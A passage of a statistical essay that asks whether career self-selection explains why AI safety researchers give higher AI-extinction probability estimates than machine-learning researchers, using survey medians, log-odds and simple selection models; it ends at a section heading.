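# Can selection alone explain why AI safety researchers give higher catastrophe estimates than machine-learning researchers?

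## The selection argument and the terms it needs

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the leading venues for artificial intelligence research. The survey includes a question on the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. A person's answer to a question of this kind is their catastrophe estimate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median estimate of 10% for the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

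In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run future) asked their guests a similar question. They described the guests as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%.

The first group consists of machine-learning researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. The second comes from the community of safety researchers, who work mainly on reducing severe risks from AI through technical research, strategy or governance. The two questions were worded somewhat differently and the surveys were fourteen months apart. Even so, few people who follow the subject would be surprised that the safety researchers gave higher estimates, though they disagree about the reason.

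Why the estimates differ matters to anyone who wants to use an expert's estimate. Laypeople can usually rely on expert consensus, as Hanania observes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, but there is none here. A quarter of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. If AI safety researchers give higher estimates still, they may have learned something from studying the danger full time that the others have not, but they may also have been more worried to begin with.

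### The argument as people make it

The second possible explanation is the selection argument. People who think the risk is large have a much stronger reason to spend a career on it than people who think it is negligible. The field therefore attracts people with high estimates, and a survey of it would find high estimates even if nobody in it had ever changed their mind.

The selection argument comes up in almost every online discussion of these surveys. When the February 2026 results appeared, one commenter wrote that the label "AI safety leaders" already picks out people with high concern, so their average must be higher than that of experts in general. The commenter thought the same was true, to a lesser extent, of forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, since people who expect it in the distant future feel less urgency. The commenter added that people who worry mainly about the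 present harms of AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. The organisers had already acknowledged much of this, describing their respondents as a self-selected group, probably skewed towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserved attention.

Guests at such a summit have passed through several filters, since they chose the field, rose to some prominence in it, and then received an invitation. Another commenter complained about the last step, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas. That complaint is about who answered the survey, and it could be correct even if the field as a whole were open to every opinion. The selection argument itself concerns the first step, the choice of career.

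Selection can raise a group's median estimate without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a town council calls a meeting about a dangerous road junction, and 100 people live nearby. Sixty of them put the chance of a serious accident this year at 2%, twenty at 10%, and twenty at 40%. The more worried people are, the more likely they are to come, so the meeting draws 3 people from the first group, 5 from the second and 10 from the third. If a council officer polls these 18 people before anyone speaks, their median estimate is 40%, compared with 2% for the whole neighbourhood.

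The 100 residents are the pool, the people from whom the group draws its members. The entry rate, the share of the pool that joins, is 18%. Selection is a difference between groups that arises because people with different prior views join them. If the meeting itself had frightened people, the difference would have another cause, but a poll at the end of the evening would look much the same.

Something close to this happened at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers adapted AI Impacts' question and put it to the audience before the event began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with a median of 5% among the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The paper lists self-selection as a likely cause of the difference, along with changed wording, a different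 answer format, the different populations and more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys. The speakers cannot have caused the difference, but earlier reading or conversations could have, and the survey could not detect their influence.

### Replies and a related point

One reply to the selection argument is that selection may also have lowered the forecasters' estimates. In a discussion of a forecasting tournament where AI specialists had given higher risk estimates than forecasters with strong track records, one commenter suggested that people who overestimate the danger are more likely to become safety experts. Another granted that perhaps only people with estimates above 1% enter the field, but added that forecasters with such estimates may already have left forecasting for safety work, in which case the remaining forecasters are the ones who weren't worried.

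The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how many people leave. At the junction meeting, the 82 residents who stay at home still have a median of 2%. Their average estimate is 8.1%, down from 11.2% for the whole neighbourhood, which is a modest change next to the hall's average of 25.3%. A small field can choose its members very selectively and hardly change the large group they come from. The reply therefore matters much for a large profession only if a substantial share of the worried have left it, or if something other than safety recruitment kept them out in the first place. The second is possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, although it does so when discussing forecasts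 of when advanced AI will arrive, not catastrophe estimates.

The 1% figure in that exchange is worth checking because people often state the selection argument in this mild form. Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for December 2024. Removing everyone in the lowest quarter moves the median to the 62.5th percentile of the original group, which lies somewhere between 10% and 25%. Screening out the people who think the risk negligible therefore raises the median, but not to 25%. To account for the whole difference, selection also has to favour higher estimates among people who already take the risk seriously.

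Nuño Sempere, a forecaster sceptical of high estimates, argues that selection also affects which arguments people find and pass on. A community that believes in a danger spends years building the case for it, and its members circulate the versions they find most convincing. No community of similar size and motivation is building the case against it. A newcomer who reads everything available may therefore find a one-sided collection, even if each piece in it is honest.

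Selection of arguments and selection of people are rival explanations of the survey figures, even though both are called "selection". Lopsided arguments change people's minds after they enter the field, so they would raise estimates even among people who had joined at random. Only selection of people explains the figures without anyone being persuaded.

### Median, mean and log-odds

Both headline figures are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 25.2%. If the most worried person then lowers their answer from 90% to 30%, the mean falls to 13.2% and the median stays at 10%.

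Most catastrophe estimates are low and a minority are very high, so the mean exceeds the median, often by a lot. In 2023 the machine-learning researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Among the safety leaders the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Comparing one group's mean with the other group's median can shrink the gap to 25% against 18.3% or widen it to 34% against 5%, and popular accounts sometimes mix the two measures.

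The next choice is how to measure the distance between two probabilities. Subtraction treats the step from 10% to 25% as equal to the step from 50% to 65%, because both are 15 percentage points, although the first multiplies the stated risk by 2.5 and the second by only 1.3. Subtraction also makes the step from 1% to 10% look smaller than the step from 10% to 25%, when many people would regard it as the larger change of opinion.

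Log-odds avoid this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For 10% the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9, and ln(1/9) is −2.20. The same two steps give the other values that recur in the surveys:

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05/0.95 = 1 to 19 | ln(1/19) = −2.94 |
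| 10% | 0.10/0.90 = 1 to 9 | ln(1/9) = −2.20 |
| 25% | 0.25/0.75 = 1 to 3 | ln(1/3) = −1.10 |
| 50% | 0.50/0.50 = 1 to 1 | ln(1) = 0 |

The gap between the two groups is the difference between their medians on this scale. With medians of 10% for machine-learning researchers and 25% for safety leaders, the gap is −1.10 − (−2.20) = 1.10. This is the logarithm of 3, so the median safety leader's odds are three times those of the median machine-learning researcher. If we use the 2023 median of 5% for machine-learning researchers instead, the gap is 1.85 and the odds differ by a factor of 19/3, or about 6.3.

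Differences in log-odds can be read as differences in evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a new piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much likelier that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. On the logarithmic scale, this multiplication becomes addition. A gap of 1.10 is therefore the disagreement between two otherwise identical people if one of them has seen a single piece of evidence three times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. That is a real difference of opinion, but not a huge one. Unlike probabilities, which stop at 0 and 1, log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so a bell curve can describe the disagreement within a group. The group's spread is the standard deviation of that curve in log-odds.

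The scale also has drawbacks. It treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as a distance of 2.31, more than twice the gap under discussion, although a person might behave identically at either number. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, and some respondents answer 100%. These problems affect medians less than means. Converting answers to log-odds preserves their order, so the middle answer stays in the middle and the median can be converted directly. Converting the mean directly gives a different result from averaging the log-odds. For example, answers of 1% and 50% average 25.5% as probabilities, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 9%.

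### Three questions

Much of the quarrel over the selection argument comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

Whether selection could produce a gap this size depends on the spread of opinion in the pool, the entry rate, and how strongly a person's estimate affects the decision to enter. If everyone in the pool held the same view, filtering could not make the entrants differ from the rest. Machine-learning researchers do disagree widely. Portfolio reports that 26% of them gave an estimate of at least 25%, so many people in that profession already think as the median safety leader does. It takes a model to work out whether plausible patterns of entry would bring them into safety research in the right proportions.

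Arithmetic cannot show whether selection produced the gap, because persuasion by colleagues or knowledge gained on the job could produce the same two medians. To find out, we would need people's estimates from before they entered the field as well as after. A survey of established safety researchers provides only the later estimates.

If selection did produce the gap between the two groups, that would not show which group is nearer the truth. The residents who came to the meeting may be the nervous ones, or they may live beside the junction and have seen the near misses. Either way, they came because of what they already believed, and their choice to come doesn't show how they formed that belief. For the junction, one could check the accident record over the following years, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe. Full selection would, however, make the safety researchers' agreement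 with one another weaker evidence. If the field admits mainly people who already hold a high estimate, the hundredth member who holds one adds very little to the evidence from the first.

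## What the surveys asked and how large the gap is

The gap of 1.10 comes from comparing one pair of surveys. AI Impacts has polled machine-learning researchers four times since 2016, and other teams polled safety researchers twice in 2021 and once in 2026. Depending on which two surveys are compared, the gap runs from about 0.75 to about 2.10, and much of that range reflects differences in the surveys' wording and timing.

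### Machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

The first wave, in 2016, had 352 respondents. AI Impacts asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist and to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. It defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, such as human extinction. The medians add up to only 80% because each was calculated separately. The 5% is close to a catastrophe estimate but not identical to one, because respondents could count a terrible outcome short of extinction as extremely bad and were told to assume that such machines would exist.

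In the 2022 wave, 738 authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences responded. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. AI Impacts also added two questions that explicitly mentioned extinction, which had medians of 5% and 10%. Its report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggests that the variation might mean little, since different people answered each question and the median was near the divide between 5% and 10%. The organisers found it more interesting that the new medians were as high as the one for "extremely bad". People who had put 5% on an extremely bad outcome had apparently not been thinking of milder disasters.

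The third wave, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2022. Alongside the five-outcome question, AI Impacts now had three questions directly about extinction, which it gave to different respondents. The general version covers extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline or specified mechanism. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put this question to 241 language models and gives the human answers for comparison. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

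The other two versions narrow the event. One adds a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%. (IFLScience mistakenly reported both of these medians as means.) The other specifies human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and its median was 10%. Taken literally, the 5% for the general question and the 10% for loss of control cannot both be right, because the general question also covers catastrophes from loss of control. Each respondent may have been consistent, since nobody had to reconcile the two answers. But the change of wording moved the median by 0.75 in log-odds within one profession in one month, which is two-thirds of the gap between the professions.

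Rounding explains part of this. People asked for the probability of something unprecedented tend to answer with round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median moves in jumps. According to a passage IFLScience quotes from the 2023 paper, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version. The median of the general version was 5%, so fewer than half of its respondents gave at least 10%. An increase of nine percentage points or less in that share would have been enough to move the median to 10%, with most people's answers unchanged.

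The fourth wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, sampled people who had published at one of six venues in 2023, and 1,580 of them entered the analysis. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, a rise of 0.75 in log-odds. The mean, which doesn't jump between round answers as the median does, rose by only 0.15 in log-odds. Portfolio also pools the three extinction questions, which drew 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median sits almost exactly on the edge of a large cluster of round answers.

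Opinion has not moved steadily in one direction either. On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a year in which chatbots became famous. The 2023 sample was almost four times as large, so the two groups may not be strictly comparable, but the drop suggests caution about reading a trend into two surveys.

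Respondents who put a 5% or 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome are not necessarily pessimistic about AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Safety researchers, 2021 and 2026

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They included researchers at his institute, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, university centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) contains the answers of the 44 who replied.

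Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted. Neither question mentioned extinction. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%. Individual answers varied widely, with one person giving roughly 2% to both questions and another giving 98% and 96%.

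In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents in that category (58%) did. The other eight gave 10% or less, which is no more than the median machine-learning researcher gave in December 2024 to a differently worded question.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed much the same community in the same year as Bensinger and found a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. In log-odds, their median is lower than Bensinger's by 0.81 on his first question and by 1.35 on his second. The two surveys therefore differ by about as much as safety researchers differ from machine-learning researchers. Such surveys have few respondents, and these two asked different questions, so neither measures precisely what safety researchers think.

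The organisers of the February 2026 summit asked a simpler question: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, a mean of 34.1% and a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. A quarter of the answers were 14% or less, and another quarter were 50% or more. The most common answers fell between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster from 50% upwards. Nine people gave 70% or more.

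The summit question is much closer in wording to the AI Impacts question than Bensinger's two questions are, but the people who answered it are a worse match for AI safety researchers. The summit was for leaders in work on existential risk of every kind, and some of the guests presumably work on engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Bensinger polled working safety researchers, but asked them about something different from what AI Impacts asked.

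### The gap for different pairs

The table below compares the safety surveys with their closest reasonable machine-learning medians. For the two 2021 safety surveys, that median is 5%, because the AI Impacts median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The last column gives the ratio between the two groups' odds.

| Machine-learning researchers | Safety researchers | Gap in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
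| 5% (2016 and 2022) | 10% (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) | −2.20 − (−2.94) = 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 10% (December 2024) | 25% (summit, 2026) | −1.10 − (−2.20) = 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 5% (2016 and 2022) | 20% (Bensinger, first question, 2021) | −1.39 − (−2.94) = 1.56 | 4.8 |
| 5% (October 2023) | 25% (summit, 2026) | −1.10 − (−2.94) = 1.85 | 6.3 |
| 5% (2016 and 2022) | 30% (Bensinger, second question, 2021) | −0.85 − (−2.94) = 2.10 | 8.1 |

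(The gaps come from unrounded log-odds, so the subtractions can be out by 0.01.)

The safety researchers' median is higher in every pair, but the size of the gap is much less certain, partly because of sampling error. The quartiles of the summit answers are 14% and 50%, which are 1.82 apart in log-odds. If the answers follow a bell curve on that scale, their standard deviation is about 1.35, and the standard error of a median from 59 people is about 0.22. A 95% interval for the summit median then runs from roughly 18% to 34%, so the gap with the December 2024 wave could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.53 in log-odds. The real uncertainty is wider because this calculation treats the guests as a random sample of safety researchers, which they are not.

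Comparing means instead of medians avoids the jumps that rounding causes. The summit mean of 34.1% has log-odds of −0.66, compared with −1.50 for the December 2024 mean of 18.3% and −1.64 for the October 2023 mean of 16.2%. The differences are 0.84 and 0.98. By this measure, the choice of wave makes little difference, and the gap between the groups is somewhat smaller than the gap between their medians.

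The groups differ most among their least worried members. With Hanania's quartiles for December 2024, the distance in log-odds is 1.10 at the upper quartile (25% against 50%), the same as at the median, but 2.78 at the lower quartile (1% against 14%). None of the 59 guests gave an answer below 5%, so an explanation of the gap has to cover the absence of very low estimates as well as the higher median.

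### What inflates the gap and what shrinks it

The summit question covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while the AI Impacts question covers only AI. This difference inflates the safety figure, but nobody asked the guests to split their answers by cause, so we can only guess by how much. If 3 of the median guest's 25 percentage points came from pandemics, nuclear war and other non-AI causes, the estimate for AI alone would be 22%, and the gap would fall from 1.10 to 0.93. If 5 points did, the gap would fall to 0.81. Both allowances are probably generous for people who regard AI as the main threat.

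The deadline has the opposite effect. The general AI Impacts question has none, so machine-learning researchers can count a catastrophe in the 23rd century, while summit guests can't. Giving both groups the same deadline would lower the machine-learning researchers' estimates, if it changed them at all. The change would probably be small, because the 100-year version of the question produced the same median in 2023 as the undated version.

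Disempowerment is harder to compare. AI Impacts counts only disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction. The summit organisers required only that it be permanent, which includes more futures, and the guests disagreed about which ones. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. In the online discussion of the results, one safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at around 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. The two estimates, 35% and 9%, are 1.7 apart in log-odds, so for this person, changing the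 definition of catastrophe from takeover to extinction shifts the estimate by more than the main gap.

Bensinger's questions are broader still. A future can be wonderful and still be drastically less valuable than it might have been, as one of his respondents pointed out, explaining that he or she had split the difference between that reading and a reading on which the world is destroyed. Several others gave a second number for a second reading:

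- One answered 50% to the second question but thought 15% nearer the mark on the most plausible narrow reading, a difference of 1.73 in log-odds.
- Another would have gone from 56% to 38% by taking the phrase about deployers' intentions literally (0.73).
- A third, who expected instant death and had answered 96%, would have said about 85% if a death that the deployers were reckless about did not count as unintended (1.44).

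All three of these second numbers are lower than the first. But Bensinger's questions leave out some routes to catastrophe. His second question excludes the deliberate use of an obedient AI to seize power or kill people, which would count in the AI Impacts survey. The comments suggest that the broader outcome in his questions raises the estimates more than the narrower cause lowers them, so his medians probably overstate the respondents' catastrophe estimates. The gap of 2.10 is therefore the least trustworthy figure in the table.

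Timing is the other large uncertainty in the main pair. The December 2024 wave came fourteen months before the summit and fourteen months after the previous wave, and the machine-learning median doubled between the two waves. If it rose by another 0.75 by February 2026, it would stand at 19%, and the gap with the summit would be only 0.35. This is a lower extreme and not a likely value, because so much of the earlier doubling came from the median crossing from one round number to the next. If the median instead rose by 0.15, as the mean did, it would be about 11% and the gap would be 0.95. Without a machine-learning survey from 2026, choosing between these figures is a judgement, but it is fairly clear that any effect of timing would make the measured gap too large. AI systems improved greatly in 2025, and the safety leaders answered after those improvements, while the machine-learning researchers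 answered before them.

### Do such questions invite high numbers?

Some AI researchers reject the AI Impacts figures altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The article notes that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Dietterich thinks that asking in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

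A researcher who has never thought about extinction may answer with a small round number such as 5% when a survey asks for its probability. Being asked suggests that the matter is open, so 0% feels dogmatic, while 0.01% requires a confidence that few people have about anything so remote. By comparison, 5% looks modest, and choosing it may reflect politeness more than belief in the danger. Offering five outcomes, as AI Impacts did in 2016, may have a similar effect, because an unsure respondent tends to give every outcome some probability.

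Researchers appear much less concerned about existential risk when the question is open. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers named their concerns in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. A larger group than the 3% did express worries about controlling future advanced AI or aligning it with human intentions. More than 4,000 researchers took part, according to Portfolio, which observes that the result does not contradict the AI Impacts numbers. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% probability when asked about it directly may still name misinformation first in an open question, because misinformation is already happening.

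AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods responds to such criticism by noting that the organisers asked about extreme outcomes in four ways in 2023, and that the median was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that a single loaded phrase produced the figure. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because all four questions mention human extinction, so comparing them cannot show the effect of mentioning it. A better test would randomly give some researchers a neutral question about the long-term effects of AI that does not mention extinction, and code their answers.

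For the selection argument, though, the accuracy of each median matters less than whether the wording affects the two groups differently. If the wording doubles everybody's odds, both medians rise by 0.69 in log-odds and the gap stays the same. But a suggestive question should most influence people who lack a settled view, and most safety researchers must have thought about this probability before they were surveyed. So if Dietterich's criticism is right, the surveys understate the gap. If the typical machine-learning researcher would say 2% without the suggestive wording, for example, the distance to the summit median would be 2.79, and selection would have to explain a much larger gap.

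The safety surveys also had features that may have raised their estimates. Bensinger warned that his respondents knew he considered the risk high, which could have encouraged high answers, and that some might have recently followed an online debate about it. Some summit guests answered after seeing a programme and memos that stressed the danger of people using AI to seize power, which the survey listed separately from a takeover by misaligned AI. In reply to a complaint about this, an organiser said that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos or the full programme, and that many would have already thought about the questions. These effects would inflate the gap. They are probably smaller than the effect on someone meeting the question for the first time, but nobody has measured either.

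The pair with a gap of 1.10 is the best choice for the main case because it combines the most recent survey of each group, and both surveys asked directly about extinction and disempowerment. Other causes of catastrophe and the fourteen-month delay make this gap too large, while the suggestive effect of the question probably makes it too small. The stress case is 1.85, the gap between the 5% of October 2023 and the summit's 25%. It allows for the latest doubling having been mostly rounding, and for a moderate amount of the inflation that critics suspect in the machine-learning figures. A selection model that can produce a gap of 1.85 with plausible values more than accounts for the main case. If it can produce only 1.10, its explanation depends on the 10% of December 2024 fairly describing what machine-learning researchers believe.

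## Three models that turn disagreement into a gap

To test whether selection could produce the gap, we need to know how estimates vary across the pool and who leaves it to work on safety. Survey answers show how estimates vary, but we have to guess the rule for who leaves, so we try a strict rule, a loose one and one in between. Nobody appears to have published a calculation of this kind. The figures below are original arithmetic on published survey results, with the steps shown so that readers can check them.

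For now, the models assume that safety researchers are drawn from machine-learning researchers. This is a simplification, since many came from other fields, but it is convenient because large surveys of machine-learning researchers exist. Each model should reproduce the summit median of 25%, a gap of 1.10, and also come close to the rest of the summit answers.

### A curve for the pool

A middle and a spread (the standard deviation) define a bell curve. The middle is the median estimate of 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds. To find the spread, we need one more point on the curve. Portfolio reports that 26% of the researchers gave at least 25% in December 2024, so 25% sits at the 74th percentile. On any bell curve, the 74th percentile is 0.643 standard deviations above the middle. In log-odds, 25% is 1.10 above 10%, so the spread is 1.10/0.643, or 1.71.

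The same press report puts 51% of the researchers at 10% or more, which places 10% at the 49th percentile and not exactly at the 50th. The two points are then 0.668 spreads apart, and the spread is 1.64. A value of 1.7 is close to both. (The two shares pool all three extinction questions, while the median comes from the general one. The means of the pooled and general answers differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so the mixture does little harm.)

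The mean played no part in the fitting, so we can use it as a test. We cut the pool into ten equal groups, from least to most worried, and take the median estimate in each. The median of the lowest group is the 5th percentile of the pool, 1.645 spreads below the pool's median, so its log-odds are −2.20 − 1.645 × 1.7 = −4.99, which is 0.7%. The ten values are 0.7%, 1.9%, 3.4%, 5.5%, 8.2%, 12.1%, 17.6%, 25.9%, 39.3% and 64.5%. Their average is 17.9%, or 18.2% with finer groups. The survey's mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for the three questions together.

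This is a good result for a two-parameter curve. It also helps explain the high mean, because the most worried tenth contributes 6.5 of the 17.9 points, more than the least worried 60% combined.

The same method works for October 2023, when the median was 5%, or −2.94. Kauk gives 70% as the upper end of the middle 90% of answers, which makes it the 95th percentile, 1.645 spreads above the middle. In log-odds 70% is 0.85, so the spread is (0.85 + 2.94)/1.645, or about 2.3. There are three published figures to test this against:

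| | Survey, October 2023 | Curve with spread 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the quartiles | 19 points | 18.8 points (1.1% to 19.9%) |
| Mean | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 22.2 points |

The quartile distance comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 wave. It also gives the 2022 results for the same question, which only 149 people answered that year. The median was 5%, the quartiles were 19 points apart, the mean was 15.7% and the standard deviation was 22.1 points. The distribution of answers was therefore almost the same in two separate samples.

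### Where the curve fails

The smooth curve doesn't account for people rounding their answers. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 47% of respondents answered the general question with at least 10%, whereas the 2023 curve gives 37%. Part of the difference must be rounding. If everyone above 7.1%, the midpoint between 5% and 10% on a multiplicative scale, had answered 10% or more, the curve would give 44%. The curve also puts the 45th percentile at 3.8%, whereas AI Impacts notes that it was still exactly 5% in the 2023 answers.

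Rounding can also make the median misplace the middle of the curve. If we ignore the 2023 median and draw the curve through two other points, the 47% who gave at least 10% and the 5% who gave at least 70%, the spread is 1.94 and the median is 8.8%. But this curve's mean is 18.4%, more than two percentage points above the survey's 16.2%, so it fits worse than the first. Neither curve matches every reported figure for 2023.

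Answers of exactly 0% have no finite log-odds, but we can still fit the curve because percentiles only require us to know that these answers rank at the bottom. Kauk's 5th percentile is 0%, and the 2023 curve has 0.12% there, which most people would type as 0%. AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this would not change the median and would hardly affect the mean.

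The curve fits worst in the lower half of the 2024 answers. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, but the curve puts only 8% of them there, and its lower quartile is 3.4%. Many more people think the risk negligible than a symmetrical bell curve allows. A curve wide enough to pass through both quartiles, 1% and 25%, would need a spread of 2.6. With a median of 10%, its mean would be 24%, far above the survey's 18%.

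A spread of 1.7 therefore fits the upper half of the pool well and the lower half badly. The upper half matters more, because a field that attracts worried people draws most of its members from it. The effect of the poor fit in the lower half still needs checking for each model, and the checks are below.

### A sharp threshold

In the strictest selection model, everyone whose catastrophe estimate is above a certain level becomes a safety researcher, and nobody else does.

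If the most worried fraction r of the pool enters the field, half of the entrants, or r/2 of the pool, lie above the entrants' median. That median is therefore the pool's 1 − r/2 quantile. At an entry rate of 1%, it is the 99.5th percentile, which is 2.576 standard deviations above the pool's median. Its log-odds are −2.20 + 2.576 × 1.7 = 2.18, a probability of about 90%.

| Entry rate | Lowest estimate among entrants (2024 curve) | Entrants' median (2024 curve) | Entrants' median (2023 curve) |
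|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 5% | 65% | 76% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 65% | 70% |

All of these are far above 25%. With an entry rate of 1%, the gap is 4.38, four times the gap we are trying to explain. The model also predicts the wrong spread of opinion. If 5% of the pool entered, no safety researcher would have an estimate below 65%, but half of the summit guests gave 25% or less.

We can also run the model backwards, without needing a curve, to find the entry rate that gives entrants a median of 25%. Since 26% of the pool gave at least 25%, the entrants' median is 25% when those people make up half of the entrants, so the entry rate would have to be 52%. That would mean most machine-learning researchers had left for safety work, which has obviously not happened.

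A small field is an extreme selection on the catastrophe estimate only if the estimate alone decides who enters, as the sharp threshold assumes. Safety research is a tiny field, but entering it also takes an aptitude for the work, a job offer and a willingness to move, and most people who think catastrophe likely carry on with what they were doing. If 1% of the pool enters and the entrants' median estimate is only 25%, factors other than the estimate must matter a great deal.

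### A threshold plus chance

In the second model, only people whose estimate of the risk is above a certain floor can enter the field, and a random few of them do. Above the floor, entry depends entirely on things other than the estimate. A floor of 1% gives the mild version of the selection argument, in which somebody who thinks the risk is 0.1% never considers the field.

Let F be the share of the pool below the floor. The entrants are a random sample of the remaining 1 − F, so half of that remainder is below their median. Their median is therefore the pool's F + (1 − F)/2 = (1 + F)/2 quantile. For example, a floor of 5% is 0.44 spreads below the middle of the 2024 curve, which makes F 33%. The entrants' median is then at the pool's 66.5th percentile, 0.426 spreads above the middle. Its log-odds are −2.20 + 0.426 × 1.7 = −1.47, or 19%.

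| Floor | Share of pool below it | Percentile of the entrants' median | Entrants' median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 54th | 12% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 33% | 67th | 19% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 50% | 75th | 26% | 1.15 |

The formula doesn't include the entry rate. The people who enter are a random sample of those eligible, so the median is the same whether one in ten enter or one in a thousand.

A floor of 1% moves the median by about a sixth of the required distance. But the curve's lower half is wrong, which matters here because the floor's effect depends on how many people are below it. If we instead exclude the lowest quarter of the survey's respondents, the entrants' median is at the 62.5th percentile, which is 16% on the curve. That gives a gap of 0.54, half of what we need. Even this overstates the floor's effect, because people who gave exactly 1% would pass a floor of 1%. So it is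 probably true that nobody goes into AI safety believing the risk is zero, but this explains at most half of the gap.

A floor of 10% gets the median almost exactly right, and this can be checked without the curve. Among researchers, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The second group is just over half of the first, so a random sample of the first would have a median of about 25%. The rest of the distribution also fits well. The entrants' quartiles would be 16% and 44% and their mean 32%, compared with 14%, 50% and 34% at the summit.

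However, the lowest summit answer was 5%, which a floor of 10% rules out. That one answer could be a mistake, or could come from somebody whose estimate had fallen since they joined. But earlier surveys of safety researchers had many more low answers: half of the people whom Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed gave 10% or less, as did eight of the 19 people at leading organisations who answered Bensinger's broader first question. If we lower the floor to 5% to include these people, the median falls to 19% and about a third of the gap remains.

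A floor is also a strange model of how people choose careers. It implies that someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 9% would never go into safety research, while someone at 11% would be as likely to do so as someone at 90%. There is no obvious reason for either. A 9% chance of extinction is alarming, and someone who believes it has most of the reasons to enter the field that someone at 11% has.

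For the October 2023 curve, a floor of 1% gives a median of 10%, a floor of 5% gives 20%, and a floor of 10% gives 29%. A median of 25% would require a floor of 7.6%, which the same low estimates rule out.

### Graded entry

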